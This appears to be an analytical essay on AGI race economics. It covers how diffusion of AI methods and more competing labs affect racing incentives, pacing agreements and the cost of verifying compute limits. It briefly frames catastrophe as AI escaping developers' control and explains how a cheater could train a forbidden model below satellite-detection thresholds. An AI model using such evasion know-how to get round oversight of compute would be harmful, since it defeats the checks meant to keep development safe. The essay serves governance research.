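Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, and every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe. Building AGI is then worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is below one third. If three firms race and the chance is 25%, building AGI is worth 25 on average to the firm that does it. If six firms race and the chance rises to 40%, it is worth −20. But a firm that drops out still loses 200 if one of the other five causes a catastrophe, and it gives up its chance of gaining 100.

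Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). The situation is much like the trap Tan describes for two rivals in *The Suicide Region*, but Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn add that the entry of new firms can be enough to push firms into it.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI riskier. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI riskier in a market with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

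Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result suggests how diffusion might affect safety, though they don't study it directly. Newcomers compete with existing companies for the same advanced chips, so it is fair to treat the pool of resources as fixed in the short run. Diffusion also makes training cheaper, which might act like giving every firm more resources. If so, it would improve safety while there are few developers and reduce it once there are many. A leaked method could then improve safety at first but reduce it a few years later, after enough companies had used it to enter the race.

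In this model, a newcomer can improve the outcome if it is a cautious public project, because it gives society a safer route to AGI and encourages private competitors to be more careful. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Switzerland is developing something similar. Diffusion would make it easier for a government to start such a project, but most companies that enter because of it will have ordinary commercial motives.

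### The racing hurdle

The most useful model for weighing a weaker contest against more rivals is in the economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The model follows several AI labs through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

In Gan's model, each lab divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5%, so a lab only chooses how to split the rest between capability research and customers. Computing power keeps growing whatever the labs do, so giving even a small share to capability research eventually gets them to the end.

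Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. But the labs also spend longer with systems that may already be dangerous, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. In Gan's main scenario the first effect is larger, so an extra month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, the monthly danger of catastrophe added up over the takeoff.

The racing hurdle is how much an extra month must reduce the whole industry's hazard before a lab will accept the delay. It equals

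*Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *k* is contest sensitivity and *p* is the prize's share of the labs' total value. In this model, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^*k*.

Gan's main scenario has three labs, with *r* = 0.25% and *k* = 0.075. A year's head start then multiplies a lab's odds by about 2.5. For example, if each lab is worth 100 without the prize and the prize is worth 300, the total is 600 and *p* is one half. A lab level with its two rivals has a one-in-three chance of winning, so it is worth 200 on average.

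If this lab arrives a month earlier than planned, its chance of winning rises by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 5, or 2.5% of the lab's 200. Getting its money a month sooner is worth another 0.25%, for a total gain of 2.75%. In Gan's main scenario, each lab causes only a third of the industry's hazard, so the lab speeds up until another month of haste would add three times 2.75%, or 8.25%, to the hazard if every lab did the same.

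If a common rule set the same pace for every lab, no lab would gain a better chance of winning, because all would move together. In choosing that pace, the industry would weigh all of the hazard against the 0.25% gain from earlier arrival. It would accept a month of delay that improved safety by at least 0.25%, while racing labs demand 33 times as much.

### Two, three and four labs

An extra lab raises the first term of the formula because each lab causes a smaller share of the total hazard and ignores more of the harm from its own speed. It raises the second term because each lab has one more rival to take the prize from. The prize's share of total value falls as labs join, but not fast enough to cancel this increase.

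With the other parameters unchanged, the hurdle rises from 5.0% a month for two labs to 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Gan calculates how the higher hurdle would change the labs' behaviour.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
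| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, *k* halved | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, *k* doubled | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Halving the sensitivity cuts the risk from 75% to 49% without any agreement, which supports the hopeful argument. The best common rule could cut it only slightly further, to 47%, if it could delay AI by at most a year. Reducing the prize's share from a half to a quarter has the same effect as halving *k*, since the formula multiplies the two.

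But diffusion could raise *k* if developers all learn the same methods, though it would reduce *k* if customers could easily switch to a model that arrived a few months later. In this model, doubling *k* is as bad as adding a fourth or fifth lab.

The result for four or five labs is less believable. In the model, they use 95% of their computing power for capability research and 5% for safety, which leaves none for customers. They do this because they earn nothing from customers during the takeoff. Real companies need that income to pay for their chips, so they would probably stop well short of 95%.

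### A weaker contest against more labs

Diffusion could weaken the contest and bring in more labs at the same time. The hurdle shows how many extra labs would cancel a given improvement. The next table applies Gan's formula with *r* = 0.25%, *k* = 0.075 or half that, and *p* = 3 / (3 + *N*). Only the figures for two, three and four labs in the first column are Gan's own results.

| Labs | Hurdle (% a month) | Hurdle with *k* halved (% a month) |
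|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 8.25 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 14.0 | 7.75 |
| 7 | 15.25 | 8.5 |

With three labs, halving *k* cuts the hurdle from 8.25% to 4.5%. Adding labs while *k* stays halved raises it again, to 7.75% with six labs and 8.5% with seven. So if diffusion halved the sensitivity of the contest but brought in four more labs, each lab would race slightly harder than the original three did. If it brought in only one or two, each lab would still race less than the original three did.

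A weaker contest does not change the first term, *Nr*, which comes from labs ignoring the harm they do to each other. With 33 labs, this term would reach 8.25% even if there were no contest. That is far more frontier developers than anyone expects soon, but the term matters with fewer labs when AI is less dangerous.

Gan also fits the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, instead of 75%. The hurdle for three racing labs is then about 1.7% a month, of which *Nr* makes up 0.75 percentage points. With these numbers, two extra labs are enough to undo the benefit of halving *k*. Someone who thinks AI is only moderately dangerous should therefore expect less help from a weaker contest.

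The formula assumes every newcomer is a full rival with as much computing power as the others. Labs that enter through diffusion are usually smaller and start some months behind. At this level of sensitivity, though, a lab that is six months behind still has 64% of the odds of a lab that is level.

### Publishing everything at once

In Gan's model, the most extreme form of diffusion, in which every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings, removes the problem completely. All labs then work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead by moving faster. Each lab's research brings AI closer for everyone and adds to a danger that everyone shares. A lab deciding whether to speed up therefore weighs the whole extra hazard against the benefit of earlier arrival, which is the same comparison that would be used to set a common rule.

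If labs publish all their findings, the hurdle falls to *r* and no longer depends on the number of labs, *N*. Labs then slow to the coordinated pace without an agreement to slow down, though they would need to be sure that everyone was publishing everything. Removing the contest while each lab keeps its own findings has a weaker effect, leaving the hurdle at *Nr*.

Real releases fall short of this in several ways. A company that publishes with a delay keeps a head start for that long. With Gan's *k* and three otherwise level labs, a four-month head start raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 40%. A company can also publish one model while keeping its best research private. Published findings reach foreign rivals as well, a channel that Gan leaves out of this paper. (A separate paper deals with restraint between countries.)

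The model also covers only the danger that AI escapes its developers' control, not the harm that criminals or terrorists could do with published methods. Open releases from labs that are behind don't remove the leading labs' reward for speed. The leading labs would have to publish too, and they have the least reason to do so.

### When one lab slows down alone

A lab worried about the risk might slow down on its own and hope that others follow. In Gan's three-lab scenario, if one lab cuts its research share from 50% to 0.06%, the level a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs only to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would bring if it applied to all three.

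Dziuda and colleagues are more optimistic. In their model, a firm that makes a convincing commitment to slow down should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. Gan finds that the response depends on the size of the prize and the number of labs. Rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves if

prize / value of a lab without the prize > *N*(*N* − 2)

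and by speeding up if the left side is smaller. In Gan's scenario the left side is 3. The right side is 0 with two labs, 3 with three and 8 with four. So one rival would respond to restraint with restraint, two would hardly react to a small change, and three would speed up if they weren't already going as fast as they could.

Labs can also partly undo the benefit of spending more on safety. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk from three racing labs would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it would be 4%. Racing labs respond to safer technology by raising the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 75%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, which covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, to leave the race about as fast as before.

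### How much depends on the assumptions

Nobody has measured *k*. Gan assumed that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, then chose the *k* that produced this result. The 75% chance of catastrophe, the 18-month takeoff and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan calls the calibration illustrative, so the exact point at which extra labs offset the effect of a weaker contest shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

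The calibration also fails under some reasonable assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of *k* makes three labs spend exactly half their computing power on research, because they would spend more than that even without a contest. In surveys of AI researchers, median estimates of the risk are 5% to 10%. Those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the model should use a higher number, but it isn't clear how much higher.

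The calibration also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. If *k* stays at 0.075, labs race harder in a shorter takeoff, and three labs already race at full speed in a one-year takeoff. Adding more labs then can't make anyone faster, though the new labs can still add risks of their own.

The model's most important assumption about new labs is how they change the total hazard. In the main version, the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same for any number of labs. Gan assumes this to isolate how the number of labs affects their incentives. But it means a lab's own work becomes less dangerous whenever a competitor joins, which is hard to believe if the labs run separate systems.

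Gan therefore also tries a version in which each lab carries a fixed hazard. A lab's responsibility for the danger no longer shrinks as others join, so the first term of the hurdle stays at 0.75% however many labs there are. The contest term peaks at three labs and then falls, because each lab's expected share of the prize keeps shrinking. With *k* at 0.075, the hurdle is 8.25% for three labs, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five, so each lab slows down a little as a fourth and fifth enter.

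The total risk still rises with each added lab in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five, because the other labs don't slow down enough to offset the danger the new one adds. For the total hazard to stay the same when a fourth lab joins three, each lab's hazard would have to fall by a quarter. With five labs, it would have to fall by 40% from the three-lab level.

The trade-off between a weaker contest and more labs also holds in this version. With three labs, halving *k* reduces the risk from 75% to 49%, which roughly halves the cumulative hazard. If each lab's hazard then stayed the same as more joined, it would take seven labs to push the total risk above 75% again. It would probably take more, since each lab would slow down as others entered.

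## Why agreements are harder to keep with more parties

Premise 4 of the hopeful argument is that parties that race less find agreements easier to make and keep. The third objection is that new entrants undermine this, because each additional party might cheat. But premise 4 is open to doubt even with two parties.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies cooperate: they trust each other, gain a lot when everyone cooperates, lose a lot when nobody does, gain little by cheating, and lose little when someone else cheats. A smaller prize makes cooperation easier by reducing the gains and losses from cheating, but it may also make cooperation harder by reducing the gains from cooperating.

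### A smaller prize between two parties

Suppose two parties repeat the simple contest every year for a prize of 100. If they race, each spends 25 and makes an average profit of 25. If they agree to spend almost nothing, each makes about 50. A party that breaks the agreement wins nearly 100 that year, and then both race forever.

Whether cheating pays depends on how much a party cares about later years. Let *δ* be the weight it puts on next year compared with this one, so that 1 means it cares equally about both and 0 means it ignores next year. Keeping the agreement pays if

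50 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 100 + 25*δ* / (1 − *δ*)

which requires a *δ* of at least two thirds. If diffusion halves the prize, every number in the inequality halves and the answer is still two thirds. In this game, milder racing doesn't help agreement at all.

If each party also expects to lose 20 a year to accidents once either breaks the agreement, the required weight falls to 0.4, because the parties now have a shared reason to hold back. If the prize halves and the danger stays the same, the weight falls further, to 0.13. But if milder racing also halves the danger, the weight returns to 0.4. So premise 4 holds here as long as the prize shrinks proportionally more than the danger does.

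Agreements also cost money to run. If inspectors cost each party 15 a year, an agreement that raises each party's profit from 25 to 50 is worth the expense. If the prize is half as large and there is no danger, the agreement adds only 12.5, so the parties would rather race mildly than pay for inspectors.

### Pacing behind a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would pace their AI development without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster could occur that would permanently end both firms' profits.

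A firm's profit rises at a rate *α* as its own capability grows and falls at a smaller rate *β* as its rival's grows. The effective hazard summarizes the danger as the constant level of risk that would make racing from the threshold as harmful as it actually is. The firms' options depend on how large this hazard is.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only |
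| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing only |

(These results are for firms that start level at the threshold and react only to the current capabilities and the threshold, not to how they got there.)

With an *α* of 2, a *β* of 1 and a *g* of one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing, so they have nothing to agree on, however dangerous the race is for everyone else. Between the cutoffs, they face something like a stag hunt, in which both would prefer to pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race forever should race too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a slight lead gets 0.3448 by racing against such a rival and 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up, so its incentive to race is fairly small.

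A smaller prize can move the cutoffs in either direction. Suppose customers pay less for extra capability because cheap models are nearly as good, and *α* falls from 2 to 1.5. The lower cutoff then falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so at a hazard of 0.4, firms that could only race before can now also pace. If instead each firm suffers less from its rival's progress, and *β* falls from 1 to 0.5, the lower cutoff rises to 0.75. At a hazard of 0.6, firms that could pace before can now only race, because racing together has become more profitable. I think this is the most serious problem for premise 4 with two parties, since it arises when losing matters less, which is the change expected in the hopeful argument.

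The firms can reach a pacing outcome through catch-up. The leader slows to the speed of the threshold and lets the follower race until they are level, and then both pace. If the leader is far above the threshold, it won't wait, because it would give up too much growth and run too much risk. The model doesn't include copying, but a leader that is about to lose its advantage to copying anyway probably gives up less by waiting.

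Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all favour pacing.

### Hidden progress and doubtful rivals

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms can hide their newest models for a fixed time before deploying them, so a firm can break the agreement and race without being detected. A firm that races for six months while its rival develops at half speed gains a lead worth three months of racing, and keeps it even if the rival responds as soon as it finds out.

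Pacing still survives any delay when risk is very high, but at intermediate risk it survives only if the delay is short enough, and at very low risk it never survives. With the values above, a constant hazard and time measured in years, the formula gives a maximum delay of about one month at a hazard of 0.6 and about seven months at 0.9. Those hazards are very high, and the example's discount rate makes next year's profit worth only 5% of this year's, so the direction of the result matters more than the exact number of months. Outside evaluators who can see unreleased models would shorten the delay.

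*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop developing but never restart. If each of two firms sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, neither goes past the point where it would stop if its rival did. This result extends to any number of firms, so adding firms doesn't by itself ruin an agreement. Each firm that stops knows the others will see it, and the last one left prefers to stop as well.

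In a model of a race between two firms, both may race until disaster is certain if news travels slowly enough. Distrust can also lead to disaster. If a firm strongly suspects that its rival will never stop, every equilibrium of the model ends in disaster. If the suspicion is moderate, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster, and if it is weak, two rational firms will very probably stop. The model covers only two firms, but the chance that at least one rival will never stop grows quickly with the number of rivals. If a firm gives each rival an independent 10% chance of never stopping, that chance is 10% with one rival and 61% with nine.

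Faster detection isn't always better, either. When trust is moderate, it can tempt each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop.

### The same agreement with more parties

A simple repeated game shows the effect of adding parties. In each period, each of *n* parties decides whether to pace. A party that paces loses *c*, and every party, including the one that paced, gains *b*. Since *b* is smaller than *c*, no party would pace for its own benefit alone. If any party fails to pace, no party ever paces again.

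While everyone paces, each party gets *nb* − *c* per period. A defector gets (*n* − 1)*b* once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation therefore holds if the weight on the next period is at least

(*c* − *b*) / ((*n* − 1)*b*)

The effect of adding parties depends on how *b*, the benefit to each party of one party's restraint, changes with the number of parties, *n*. Either *b* may stay the same, or the benefit to each party of a complete agreement, *B* = *nb*, may stay the same, in which case *b* shrinks as parties join. The table uses a cost of 0.6.

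| Parties | Weight needed if *b* is always 0.5 | Weight needed if *B* is always 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

If *b* is fixed, more parties make cooperation easier, because a defector loses the restraint of more parties. They make it harder if *B* is fixed, but most of the added difficulty comes from the first few additional parties. The required weight rises by 0.3 between two parties and five, and never exceeds 0.6 however many join.

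The two columns correspond to the two versions of Gan's model in the previous section. If developers share a fixed total danger, each one's restraint matters less as others enter. If every developer adds its own danger, a complete agreement becomes more valuable with each new entrant. The second case is probably closer to the truth for accidents, but the agreement is easier to keep in that case only because the world without it has become worse.

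In the repeated contest for a prize, where the parties care only about winning, the required weight with *n* parties is *n* / (*n* + 1). It rises from two thirds with two parties to eight ninths with eight.

Restraint may also be worthless unless everyone joins, for example if a single reckless developer could cause a catastrophe. Once everyone has joined, nobody is tempted to cheat, since cheating destroys the benefit at once, but each party needs a lot of confidence in the others. Suppose each party gives up 0.6 by holding back and gains 1 if everyone holds back. Holding back is then worthwhile if the chance that all the others do so is above 60%. A party facing one other needs to be 60% confident in it, while a party facing nine others needs to be about 95% confident in each.

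The weight on the next period reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next period in which the victims of a defection can still respond. If five parties need a weight of 0.5, the agreement fails once they think a single defection is more likely than not to settle the race for good. Premise 1 supports premise 4 most here, because the threat to stop cooperating can still deter defection when rivals can catch up after being cheated.

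### False alarms

A party can appear to be cheating when it isn't. Suppose each party has a 2% chance per period of setting off a false alarm, and any alarm ends the agreement. In the next table, *B* is fixed at 1 and the other parties always notice real cheating.

| Parties | Periods with at least one false alarm | Average life of the agreement | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 25 periods | 0.21 |
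| 5 | 10% | 10 periods | 0.55 |
| 10 | 18% | 5 periods | 0.68 |

If *b* is fixed, ten parties would all have good reason to keep the agreement, but false alarms would still end it after five or six periods on average.

An agreement lasts longer if the parties respond less harshly to alarms. If they suspend pacing for three periods after each alarm and then resume, two parties spend 89% of their time pacing and ten spend 65%. The suspension has to be long enough to deter cheating, but each extra period increases the pacing time lost to a false alarm.

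*Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (2014), a study of how strategies evolve, finds that cooperation is harder with more players, but that cooperative strategies can persist in very large games if players punish enough. The finding about very large games applies to populations much larger than the group playing any one game. Cooperation is unlikely to persist when the whole population plays together, as frontier developers do.

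Punishment is also less believable in a large group. In the game with ten parties and a fixed *B*, if one party defects, each of the other nine still gets 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 by continuing to pace. They would rather tolerate the defector than give that up, and the defector knows it. With two parties, the victim would get 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 by continuing alone, so everyone expects it to stop.

### Olson, Oye, Grieco and Snidal

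The economist Mancur Olson made the best-known case against large groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In his argument, which corresponds to the table's column with fixed *B*, each member of a growing group gets a smaller share of the benefit from its own contribution, so it contributes less. A small group may succeed, particularly if one member gains enough from the benefit to provide it alone. A large group usually needs separate rewards or penalties for individual members. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (Barcelo and Capraro, 2014) recounts the objection to Olson, represented by the table's other column, that a larger group doesn't have to dilute anyone's gains and that the incentive to cooperate can even grow.

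Kenneth Oye's *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985) examines cooperation between states under anarchy, meaning that no higher authority can enforce their promises. Oye argued that as the number of states grows, common interests become harder to identify and terms harder to negotiate. The chance that at least one state will defect or fail to control its own people also rises, and defectors become harder to punish without hurting everyone else.

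Oye considered splitting large negotiations into smaller ones, which avoids some of these problems but requires more deals. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) notes that having few AI labs makes it easier to find partners and see violations, but that each deal still takes effort to set up and verify.

There is also an argument that having more parties makes cooperation easier. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco argued that states may refuse a deal that benefits them if it benefits a rival more, since the rival could later use its advantage against them. Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that this concern weakens quickly as the number of states grows, because a state that falls slightly behind one partner may be gaining on several others.

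The repeated game shows how much this helps. Suppose each party subtracts half of the others' average payoff from its own. With *B* fixed at 1, the required weight rises from 0.20 to 0.64 for two parties, and from 0.50 to 0.71 for five. As Snidal would expect, relative gains hinder cooperation more between two parties, and their advantage over five nearly disappears. Cooperation is still slightly harder for five, so Snidal's reply weakens the third objection in this game but doesn't reverse it.

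Snidal's argument may not apply very well to AI either, because he made an exception for cases where a few states matter much more than the rest. If the American government measures itself mainly against China, six new developers in other countries won't make it care less about Chinese gains. The argument fits competition among companies better, since a company usually has several rivals to worry about.

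### Experiments on group size

Barcelo and Capraro tested both columns of the table with people they recruited online. In one game, each player had ten cents and could put any part into a pool. Every player then received an amount equal to half the pool. Each cent contributed always returned half a cent to its giver, but it paid out two cents in total in a group of four and twenty cents in a group of forty. Players in groups of four gave an average of 3.9 cents, and those in groups of forty gave 6.9. The share who gave nothing was 48% in the smaller groups and 21% in the larger ones.

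In the other game, a player could give up 10 cents to create 30 cents for the other players to share, so each player gained the same from full cooperation whatever the size of the group. In groups of two, 41% of players cooperated, compared with 26% in groups of eleven. The differences in both games were statistically significant, though the second only narrowly (*p* = 0.04).

Barcelo and Capraro conclude that a larger group size by itself reduces cooperation, and that larger groups cooperate more only if their size raises the benefit or lowers the cost. This agrees with the repeated game, but the reasons must be different because these players met once and anonymously, so nobody could punish a cheat later. Their choices show how many people are willing to do something for a group, which may be a poor guide to how companies with shareholders behave. Each condition also had fewer than 80 players,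 with a few cents at stake.

Barcelo and Capraro describe an experiment by Grujić and colleagues that is closer to a lasting agreement, because the players met repeatedly while the cost and benefit stayed the same. Groups of two cooperated more than groups of three, but groups of three cooperated about as much as groups of four or five. The fixed-*B* column shows a similar pattern, with the biggest jump between two parties and three. If AI follows this pattern, adding a third frontier developer would harm an agreement more than adding an eighth.

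A medium number of parties may also work best. Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect*, ran a large experiment in which the benefits of cooperation rose quickly with the first contributions and then levelled off. Medium-sized groups cooperated more than small or large ones. The same pattern could hold for an agreement on AI if the first few signatories removed most of the danger.

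### Models of AI researchers and AI races

LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) model why voluntary ethics guidelines for AI so often fail in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*. They divide a population of 100 researchers into groups of up to 20, such as labs or university departments. Each researcher chooses whether to follow a norm, which requires some sacrifice. If too few members of a group follow it, everyone in the group risks losing part of what they have. Researchers then tend to copy whoever is doing better.

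Smaller groups favour cooperation at every setting of the model, because each member is more likely to make the difference between success and failure. Suppose a group needs half its members to cooperate, and every member but one has a 50% chance of cooperating. The remaining member's choice is decisive 38% of the time in a group of four and 18% of the time in a group of 20. If failure makes members lose an average of half of what they have, cooperating is worth up to 19% of what a member has in the small group and up to 9% in the large one.

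LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend agreements within many small, independent groups, easy enough to join and limited to a few demands. They doubted that UNESCO's planned recommendation on AI ethics, which needed the support of 193 member states, would do much better than the 84 sets of principles that already existed.

The model fits ethics norms better than it fits a race to build dangerous systems, because it assumes that a group's failure hurts only its own members, while successful groups prosper and attract imitators. If one careless developer could cause a disaster for everyone, a successful agreement within another group would give its members little protection. Dividing eight frontier developers into four pairs would make each promise easier to keep, but every pair would still be in danger from the other three.

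*To regulate or not* (2019) models an AI race in which unsafe teams develop faster than safe ones but risk losing everything in a disaster, and teams imitate successful strategies. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast and the race is short, all teams are better off if everyone is safe once the chance of disaster exceeds 33%. But safe behaviour spreads only if that chance is above 78% with two teams, or above 94% with five. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins. When the chance of disaster is between 33% and 94%, five teams would need regulation or an enforceable agreement to reach the outcome that is best for all.

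Direct tests with more than two players are rare. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models in groups of up to five play a version of the race that Fernández Domingos and Han ran with people. Unsafe choices didn't rise or fall steadily between three and five players, and the pattern differed from model to model. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the game, so this is weak evidence about how companies would behave.

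### Whether a small core is enough

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI is harder to coordinate than earlier weapons, partly because it involves a large and growing number of companies, universities, states and open-source communities, and none of them can coordinate the rest. An open-source project may have no one who could sign an agreement for it. An agreement that all of these parties had to join would be hopeless, but most of them are far from the frontier, and a smaller group might be able to pace development while the others stay outside.

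In the repeated game, each member of a core of *m* parties gets *mb* − *c*, so the core needs more than *c* / *b* members to gain. With ten equal parties, a *B* of 1 and a cost of 0.6, it needs at least seven. In a core of seven, each member gets 0.1, while each of the three outsiders gets 0.7 without pacing. Every party would rather be an outsider, but a core of exactly seven can still hold together because if one member left, the other six would no longer gain by pacing, and the leaver would lose its 0.1 too.

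Concern about relative gains makes this worse, because restraint helps outsiders more than members. If each party again subtracts half of the others' average gain from its own, seven members would prefer no agreement, so the core needs eight. Snidal's argument works for deals that enrich the parties to them, but members of a pacing agreement fall behind everyone who hasn't joined.

Unequal parties need a much smaller core. Suppose three leading developers create most of the danger, so that restraint by each of them is worth 0.25 to every developer, while restraint by the other seven together would add only another 0.25. If the three leaders pace on their own, each gains 0.75 and gives up 0.6, for a net gain of 0.15. They also can't leave the pacing to the other seven, who together would provide too little. If diffusion brings the seven up to the leaders' level and each developer's restraint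 is worth 0.1, the core has to grow from three to seven. Followers who catch up can therefore undo an agreement among the leaders even if no leader is tempted to cheat.

A few influential members might lead others to cooperate. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated an AI race in which players compete with their neighbours on different networks. Unsafe behaviour was much rarer on networks where a few players had many connections and most had few. When everyone had the same number of connections, the network made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that regulators could target a well-connected minority and let its influence spread. But frontier developers all compete with each other, which looks more like the evenly connected case. The idea fits the wider industry better, because hundreds of smaller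 companies build on the products and practices of a few large ones.

Members of a core could also use Olson's separate rewards and penalties. A government that controls the supply of advanced chips could penalize developers that stay outside by selling only to those that join. That works less well on a rival that can smuggle chips or make its own.

Without such pressure, a core group of developers can slow down only until outsiders overtake it. The leading American companies could probably pause together for most of a year, but a longer pause would need Chinese developers to join the group.

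## What diffusion does to the cost of verification

The fourth objection to the hopeful argument is that an agreement with more parties costs more to verify. Each new entrant is another party to inspect. Diffusion also makes cheating harder to detect, because it spreads methods that let a cheater train a forbidden system on fewer chips, and small sites are harder to find than large ones.

### What inspectors would check

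A pacing agreement could limit chips, large data centres, training runs and research. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the hardware checks into three tasks. Inspectors have to make sure that monitored data centres keep to the agreement, that all new chips go to monitored data centres, and that nobody is hiding chips elsewhere.

In a monitored data centre, inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun parts of a declared training run to see whether the declaration was true. If they still had doubts, they could have the power cut off.

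Verifiers could track new chips because so few companies can make them. TSMC produces almost all of the advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Going from two AI developers to eight barely affects this task, since all eight buy chips from the same factories.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. They use a count by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, but around a million might remain untraced.

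### One inspectorate or many

If one inspectorate serves everybody, *n* parties need *n* inspections. If each pair of parties arranges to inspect each other, they need *n*(*n* − 1). Going from two parties to eight therefore raises the number of inspections from 2 to 8 under one inspectorate, and from 2 to 56 under pairwise arrangements.

Whether parties will pay for this depends on what they gain. In the previous section's yearly contest for a prize of 100, an agreement between two parties was worth 25 a year to each, and inspections cost each 15. With *n* parties, each makes 100/*n*² by racing and 100/*n* under an agreement, so each party's gain from an agreement shrinks as more parties join.

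| Parties | Gain from agreement, each | Cost each, one inspectorate | Cost each, mutual inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 22 | 15 | 30 |
| 5 | 16 | 15 | 60 |
| 8 | 11 | 15 | 105 |

A common inspectorate is worth paying for with up to five parties, but mutual inspection is already too expensive with three. A shared danger would make a common inspectorate affordable for more parties. If racing also cost each party 20 a year in accidents, eight parties would gain about 31 each, which is easily enough to pay for a common inspectorate but still not enough for seven inspections each.

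A common inspectorate needs legal powers in every country that has a frontier developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that have no frontier developer yet and reports that almost none of their evaluation bodies can act on their findings. If one of these places gained a frontier developer, the inspectorate would have to start nearly from scratch there.

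### Smaller sites

Suppose better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A forbidden training run that takes 10^26 operations today would take a twenty-seventh of that, or about 3.7 × 10^24, in three years.

Assume that one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and that the cheater wants the result in 100 days. Each chip does about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in that time, so today's run needs about 29,000 chips.

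| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s for 100 days | Power | What the site looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 29 MW | Large cooling plant, usually visible to satellites |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 | 10 MW | Near the limit of reliable detection |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hotel or supermarket |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 120 | 0.1 MW | About the size of a shipping container |

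Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for reliably detecting a data centre at about 10,000 H100s or their equivalent. By their account, a data centre of that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building.

In this example, the run falls below the limit after about one year. A run needing ten times as many operations would fall below it only two years later. A cheater could also get below the limit today by spreading the run over 300 days. Some proposed treaties would ban much smaller runs. The strictest limit on total training compute that Koopmanschap and Barten list is 10^24 operations, which about 290 chips could do in 100 days.

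The limit of 10,000 chips is based on a single study, in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

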